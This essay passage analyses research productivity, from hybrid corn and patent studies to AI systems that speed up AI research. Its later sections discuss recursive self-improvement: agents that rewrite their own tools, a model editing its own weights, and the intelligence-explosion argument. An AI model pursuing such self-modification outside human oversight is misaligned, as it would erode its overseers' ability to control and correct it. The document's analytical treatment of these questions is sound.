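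The dates are not very secure. In a 2023 version based on 173,031 works, Almelhem and colleagues placed both the separation from religion and the change in industrial works in the seventeenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of English productivity growth to about 1600. If the newer dates are right, the change in language came more than a century later, so it could have helped sustain growth but not start it. Printed language also shows what authors valued, and mechanics may have worked differently.

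Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, used a more local measure, subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a French reference work of the mid-eighteenth century. Their list covered more than 7,000 subscriptions in 193 French cities. Cities with more subscribers per inhabitant grew faster once French industrialisation began. Literacy was higher in more developed cities but did not predict growth.

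Squicciarini and Voigtländer combined British patent records with a survey of French firms from the 1840s and found that places with more subscribers had more productive firms in the industries where technology was changing fast. This suggests that educated elites helped to adopt new machines, many of them British, but it is weaker evidence that they invented differently.

The First World War is a clearer test of open exchange. Scientists in the Allied countries and the Central Powers largely lost access to each other's new work in 1914, and a boycott of scientists from the Central Powers prolonged the break after the war. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), the economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on research from home.

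After 1914, scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals and produced less research that led to Nobel nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

The war disrupted everyone's work, so comparing the two groups is more informative than a before-and-after count. The comparison shows that access to recent results makes scientists more productive. In the equation, the break reduced the part of A that each scientist could use, while the rules of experiment and proof stayed the same. Publication may therefore speed up discovery mainly by letting more people use earlier results.

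### Hybrid corn, a method of inventing

Most of these practices affect many fields at once, so their effects are hard to isolate. Hybrid corn is a narrower case. In a 1957 paper, *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches called it "the invention of a method of inventing", because it was a procedure for breeding many varieties, each suited to a particular place.

Farmers had long saved seed from their best-looking ears. But wind carries corn pollen between plants, so they knew only the mother of each seed, and a good ear might owe its size to good soil. Breeders replaced this with a procedure:

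1. They fertilised each plant with its own pollen for several generations. The resulting lines were weak but nearly uniform.
2. They crossed pairs of these lines. Some crosses grew far better than either parent.
3. They grew the crosses side by side in local fields and kept the best.
4. They often crossed two successful hybrids with each other, because the weak original lines produced too little seed to sell cheaply.

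Hybrid breeding changed every part of developing a new crop variety. Breeders controlled both parents of each variety, could make the same hybrid again every year from the parent lines they had kept, and chose between hybrids by measured yield. The offspring of hybrids lose much of their vigour, so farmers had to buy new seed each season, and these repeat sales gave companies a reason to pay for further breeding.

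A breeder with 100 lines can make 4,950 hybrids that combine two lines and about 11.8 million that combine four. In 1934 the breeder Merle Jenkins showed how to predict the yield of a four-line cross from the yields of two-line crosses. This further improved how breeders sorted designs, because they could test thousands of two-line crosses and use the results to choose among millions of four-line crosses.

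Griliches measured how quickly farmers in each state adopted hybrid corn seed. In Iowa, hybrids' share of corn land rose from about a tenth to nine tenths in roughly four years in the late 1930s. Farmers in Alabama started adopting hybrids about a decade later. Seed producers first bred for the places where they expected to sell most, and farmers switched faster where they gained more. As with electric power, the gains came well after the invention.

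American corn yields stayed near 26 bushels an acre from the 1860s to the 1930s, then doubled by 1960. This looks like an example of claim (d), a lasting speed-up after a change of process, although fertiliser and machinery account for part of the rise. The method was also narrow, applying at first only to corn and later to a few other crops. Industry and agriculture may contain many such methods, just as bacteria have many small mechanisms for directing mutation, so claim (c) again seems true only of broad changes.

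### More researchers for the same growth

Corn breeding has since become much more expensive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2020) found that research to improve corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields grew no faster. The paper also covers many other fields and is the best-known test of whether research is still as productive as it was.

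They define research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. This partly adjusts for any fall in researchers' average talent, since less able researchers should earn less and so add less to the total.

The 18-fold rise in chip research described earlier comes from this study, which added up the relevant spending of about thirty semiconductor firms and eleven equipment makers. Because chip density grew at a steady rate, research productivity fell by the same factor. The fall is 8-fold on the narrowest industry-wide measure of spending and 26-fold on the broadest. For Intel alone, which was tiny in 1971, it is 347-fold.

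Duplicated work may explain part of the decline, but even if useful effort grew only as the square root of total effort, the 18-fold rise in total effort would still have raised useful effort more than fourfold.

Bloom and colleagues also estimate how strongly progress makes further growth harder. If r was constant and duplication did not matter, their estimates convert directly into values of φ.

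| Field | Research effort | Research productivity | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy since the 1930s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | −2.4 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | 0.8 |
| Corn, seed research, 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | −6.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | up 5-fold | down 12-fold | −3.5 |
| Wheat, seed research | up 6-fold | down 12-fold | −5.8 |
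| Cotton, with crop protection | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold | 1.9 |

Chips have a positive φ, so they support claim (b) even though their research productivity, measured as the percentage gain in density per researcher, fell. Density rose about three million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the number of transistors that each researcher added to a chip rose more than 100,000-fold. *Must-Read*, a comment on the website of the research organisation Equitable Growth, similarly objects that after so many doublings, it is not surprising that the next one takes more people.

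In most of the crops, as in the economy as a whole, φ is negative, which counts against claim (b).

### Does this show that the process changed?

Research productivity can fall even if claim (a) is right and the process is steady. The growth rate per researcher in the equation, r · A^(φ−1), falls whenever φ is below 1 and the stock grows, even if r never changes. The table's values of φ depend on the assumption that r is constant, so they cannot be used to test it. A research system that had become slower and more bureaucratic would give the same figures as a steady one that had used up its easier discoveries.

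Medicine offers a better test because the productivity of cancer research rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. Each published clinical trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but to just over one by 2006. If r and φ were constant, productivity would move in only one direction unless duplication also increased, so something about cancer research may have changed. But publications are a rough measure of effort, and researchers may have begun to publish more trials.

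Inventors' training has changed. The economist Benjamin Jones reported in 2009 that inventors were older than their predecessors when they first patented and worked in larger teams. Publication preserves earlier discoveries, but new researchers still have to learn them, and they have more to learn before contributing as knowledge accumulates.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that slow economic growth is a poor measure of how many ideas firms find. Firms may find as many as before but profit less from them because of regulation, weak competition or other obstacles. The researchers matched US patents to nearly all private firms with employees, and studied finding ideas separately from profiting from them.

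- Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017. So did citations and "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones.
- A firm that doubled its research spending got about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 40% more by the 2010s.
- Patenting did not generally decline once they allowed for research effort.
- Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken.

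The results depend heavily on which firms are studied. Patents per research dollar fell among companies listed on the stock market, the group many earlier studies used. Patents are also an imperfect measure of invention, because firms keep some inventions secret and the rules and motives for patenting change. Fort and colleagues argue that a flood of worthless patents would have weakened the link between patents and growth, and they found no such weakening.

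These results conflict less with those of Bloom and colleagues than the titles of the two papers suggest. Patents per unit of research correspond to r · A^φ, while Bloom and colleagues measure r · A^(φ−1). If φ is 1/2, the first rises and the second falls as the stock A grows, even though the process stays the same. The negative φ for the whole economy still conflicts with rising patents per dollar, unless productivity has become a worse measure of invention.

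*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) suggests one way that could happen. In US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, research had a growing effect on a firm's own productivity, but its results also seem to have become obsolete faster as rivals overtook them. Each firm could then gain more from research while the economy gained little. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* likewise attributes the problem to markets, where innovative firms struggle to win customers from established ones.

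### When ideas are plentiful but testing is slow

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman drew on hybrid breeding to give a different account of what limits research. He treated new ideas as crosses between old ones. The number of possible crosses grows much faster than the number of ideas, so people eventually have far more potential ideas than they can develop.

Suppose there are 100 ideas, researchers try every pair once, and 1% of pairs produce a useful new idea. The first round has 4,950 pairs and yields about 50 ideas. These create new pairs to try, and the next four rounds yield about 62, 112, 300 and 1,420 ideas. This is an explosive form of claim (b). But if researchers can test only 10,000 pairs in a round, they find about 100 new ideas in the third round and in each round after that.

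Once testing limits the rate of discovery, adding more ideas no longer raises it, so φ falls to 0. Only more effort or faster testing can raise it. Weitzman concluded that long-run growth depends on how much a society spends on turning possible ideas into usable ones. Under this account, a method like Jenkins's, which let breeders judge millions of hybrids from a few thousand trials, is worth more than another source of candidates.

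Patent records fit the idea that there are plenty of new ways to combine existing technologies. In *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015), Hyejin Youn and colleagues studied US patents from 1790 to 2010 through the codes the Patent Office uses to classify each invention's technologies. New codes have become much rarer, so inventors now seldom introduce an entirely new kind of technology. But the share of patents that combine existing codes in a new way has stayed nearly constant, and the possible combinations are far from exhausted.

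That constant share is some evidence for claim (a), since it lasted through the rise of engineers and industrial laboratories. But it only measures the mix of inventions, which could have stayed the same while each inventor became far more or less productive. The slowdown in new codes is also uncertain, because the Patent Office creates codes with hindsight and may not yet have recognised the newest technologies as separate kinds.

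## Artificial intelligence as a change in the process of research

Engineers and industrial laboratories changed how people search for new designs, but not the brains that do the searching. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that artificial intelligence would change the searcher too. An AI that understood its own program could rewrite the part that did the designing, and the improved program could then rewrite itself again. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he allowed that machine code and the laws of physics would stay fixed, but they would do none of the searching, so the part that did the searching would no longer be protected from change.

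### When results improve the searcher

In the equation dA/dt = r · N · A^φ, a protected level means that r stays the same as results accumulate. For an AI that redesigns itself, r depends on A. A simple version is r = r₀ · A^m, where r₀ is the process rate at the start and m measures how strongly better designs improve the designer. The equation becomes

dA/dt = r₀ · N · A^(φ + m).

Self-improvement therefore acts as a higher φ, like Mokyr's feedback between science and technology. With r₀ = 2, N = 1 and a starting stock of 1, as in the earlier worked example, the results are:

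| Feedback exponent φ | Process rate r | Stock at t = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | constant | 100 |
| 1/2 | grows as the fourth root of A | about 915 |
| 1/2 | grows as the square root of A | about 66 million |
| 1/2 | grows in proportion to A | infinite by t = 1 |
| −2 | constant | 3.8 |
| −2 | grows as the square root of A | 4.6 |
| −2 | grows as the cube of A | about 66 million |

Jones estimated φ at about −2 for the US economy. If φ were the same for AI research, an AI whose ability grew as the square root of its results would make little difference.

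An explosion can happen even if each improvement is harder than the last, as long as the difficulty grows more slowly than the AI's ability. Suppose an AI takes a year to double its own research speed. If every further doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months, because the AI now works twice as fast. The third takes less than seven months, and infinitely many would fit into four years. If every doubling needs twice as much work as the last, each takes a year. If every doubling needs three times as much, the first three take 1, 1.5 and 2.25 years, and progress keeps slowing down.

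Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared this threshold to the one in a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. He called the corresponding outcomes for AI a "fizzle" (k below 1), a "combustion" (slightly above 1) and an "explosion" (well above 1). He attributed the "combustion" view roughly to Hanson, who expected many AIs to speed up the whole economy together.

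The speed of growth depends on delays as well as on k. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from decaying by-products. Without that delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The delay between an AI's improvements is short if it rewrites its own software and long if it needs a new chip factory. Yudkowsky expected most of the gains to come from software.

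### The argument from human ancestry

Yudkowsky thinks human brains evolved at a steady or slightly rising pace, and this is his main evidence for large returns. Natural selection was improving the brains from outside. If they had been improving themselves, each improvement would have sped up later ones.

The 2013 paper adds three arguments to his earlier comparison of the time between species:

- The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, selection would favour a smaller brain and spend the energy elsewhere. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better wiring must have made extra brain tissue more valuable.
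- If each step had been much harder than the last, other species should have nearly caught up with the leader. Many species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the others, but only one has a full language.
- Mutations with only a tiny advantage usually die out, so the later steps in brain evolution must still have brought appreciable benefits.

Yudkowsky conceded that selection for intelligence probably intensified as human ancestors came to rely on it. Such a rise in effort, N, could explain why brains seemed to improve faster over time, in which case returns might have been only steady (φ = 0). If so, and if an AI's research ability is proportional to its intelligence (m = 1), the combined exponent is 1 and growth is exponential, but the human record does not show how fast it would be.

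Another difficulty is that selection favors reproduction, so a slightly cleverer person who attracted more mates would have spread the relevant genes without being much better at solving problems. Carter's point about observers is also a difficulty, because we could only have found ourselves in a lineage that succeeded.

### Ability to change and one-time gains

Hanson replied in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* that a system able to change how it works may lack the wisdom to do so usefully. In the equation, a system's access to its own code allows m to be above zero but does not guarantee this. Yudkowsky agreed about weak systems, which he compared to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. But he expected the middle ground to be narrow, so that a system left to itself would either get stuck or start improving very fast.

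Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gave a different explanation of the human leap, based on how fast culture accumulates learning. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outrun what its training had built up. Pope roughly estimated that a human brain updates itself more than a billion times in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning reaches the next generation, culture changes about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

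On this account, progress jumped when people began to pass on learning that other animals lose when they die. AI developers can't make a comparable gain this way, because they already put most of a training budget into one large model rather than training millions of small ones and deleting them.

Yudkowsky considered a similar objection in 2013 and replied that humans may have gone only a little way past the threshold, since AIs, unlike people, could copy whole skills to one another. Printing also raised the pace again long after speech and writing appeared. But he admitted that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim that certain gains happen only once.

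Pope concluded that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that the same standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases. Pope's explanation also covers only the period after culture began to accumulate, whereas Yudkowsky's argument about brain size concerns the millions of years before. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree less about AI research itself. Pope thought that progress could accelerate sharply around the time AI contributed more to the research than people did, though he expected a smaller jump than the one humans made.

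### Limits from computing power and experiments

Faster thinking helps some fields far more than others. Yudkowsky remarked that astronomers working twice as fast would still be limited by telescope time, while mathematicians need little except thought. Laboratories that close overnight leave their instruments idle, so their work is evidently limited more by their researchers than by their instruments.

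AI research requires many experiments, which run on chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI assistance speeds up research work but does not directly supply more chips or data. To double overall progress, it must therefore more than double the research work. If progress depended equally on work and computing power, as the square root of their product, the work would have to quadruple.

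The parts of a research project that AI does not speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go. If AI makes the work that takes up 90% of a project's time ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project goes about five times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would go only ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

### Systems that improve part of their own production

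In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's Gemini language models to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini therefore helped speed up its own training. But people chose the problems and wrote the tests, and the models did not change during the search.

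A gain of 1% is small compared with the growth in hardware. In an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, which is equivalent to growing by 1% about every four days.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues published the same month, came closer to Yudkowsky's idea. It was a coding agent (a language model with tools for reading, editing and running programs) that rewrote the code for its own tools and working methods. It kept an archive of earlier versions, including some weaker ones, because a poor version sometimes led to a better one later. After 80 rounds, it solved 50% of the real software problems on a test called SWE-bench, up from 20%. When only the original version made the changes, the agents improved less, so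 the better agents were also better at improving agents. The language model, the test and the rule for choosing versions from the archive did not change.

Newer systems work in similar ways but start from a much higher level. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, reports that ELITE improved from 60.0% to 85.6% on a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, again without changing the underlying model. Another system, AIDE², ran on its own for eight days and found seven improvements.

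Self-Rewriting went further by having a model edit its own weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does. According to Huxiu, a model with 27 billion weights improved in eight successive rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller models with the same ability to edit their weights either did not improve or got worse. This fits both Hanson's warning and Yudkowsky's remark about the chimpanzee.

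*RSI Tax* reports that checking changes accounted for 75% to 94% of the cost, according to Huxiu's summary. Weitzman described this kind of limit, where ideas are plentiful and testing is slow.

### How much of the work AI does

AI now writes most of the code at some leading laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. At Google, AI writes more than 75% of production code, though Huxiu reports that only 11.9% of proposed changes went through with very little human involvement.

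A typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company suspects is also too high.

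Such estimates have been badly wrong before. In a trial by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them faster (METR, *June August 2025 progress report*). Models have improved greatly since then, so the trial doesn't show how useful they are now, but it is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

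AI also carries out whole experiments. Anthropic gave its agents an open problem about how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours of work, for about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

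OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

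Choosing what to work on remains the main human contribution. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done. Another model, which could see how the work had turned out, rated the suggestion of the best model as of April 2026 above the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. *Technical primer*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in November 2026, also reports that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. In the terms used earlier for biology, AI has changed how variants arise more than how people select them.

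Tests by outsiders have given less impressive results on original research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. In November, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

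### Effort or process rate?

An AI agent can count as an extra researcher or as a better tool. If OpenAI's agents are researchers, and a day of their work is worth a day of a person's, they have roughly quadrupled N, the number of researchers. If they are tools, N is still the number of people and r has risen. Either way, results now feed back into the search. But extra agents need extra chips, so growth that relies on adding agents costs more and more, while a better research method raises output with the same chips.

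| Measurement | Evidence of a higher process rate? |
|---|---|
| Computing power sold doubles every nine months | no, this is effort |
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | only if agents count as tools |
| Eight times as much code per engineer | weak, because code is not a result |
| More experiments per researcher at OpenAI | weak, because computing power also grew |
| Better results from the same starting code and computing budget | yes |
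| Faster progress after allowing for people and computing power | yes |

Anthropic has a test that comes close to the fifth row. It gives each new model the same code for training a small AI and asks for a faster version. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. As in the yeast experiments, the starting point stays the same while the searcher changes. But the goal is narrow and fixed in advance, and Anthropic warns that the result does not mean it can train real models 52 times as fast.

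The best evidence for the last row is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index of many capability tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4.

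*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times its old pace with help from AI and would have been about 1.2 times its old pace without it. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so messier work may have sped up less. METR also notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

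Anthropic's safety policy contains nearly the test required for claim (d). According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speed-up must plausibly come from automated research rather than more computing power or other inputs. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold.

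Slower growth in computing hardware makes effort a less likely explanation for the speedup in progress. Epoch AI estimates that additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even steady growth in effort would not normally make progress speed up. But these estimates cover the whole industry. Anthropic's own spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, and the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year.

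A single doubling of the pace does not show that m is large enough for an explosion. If progress now continues at twice its old rate, AI has raised r once, as sex did for the yeast. Cotra calculates that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. To find out whether the acceleration does compound, METR or the laboratories would have to compare several generations of models as researchers, with the same computing power and starting code, and measure how much each generation's improvements help the next.
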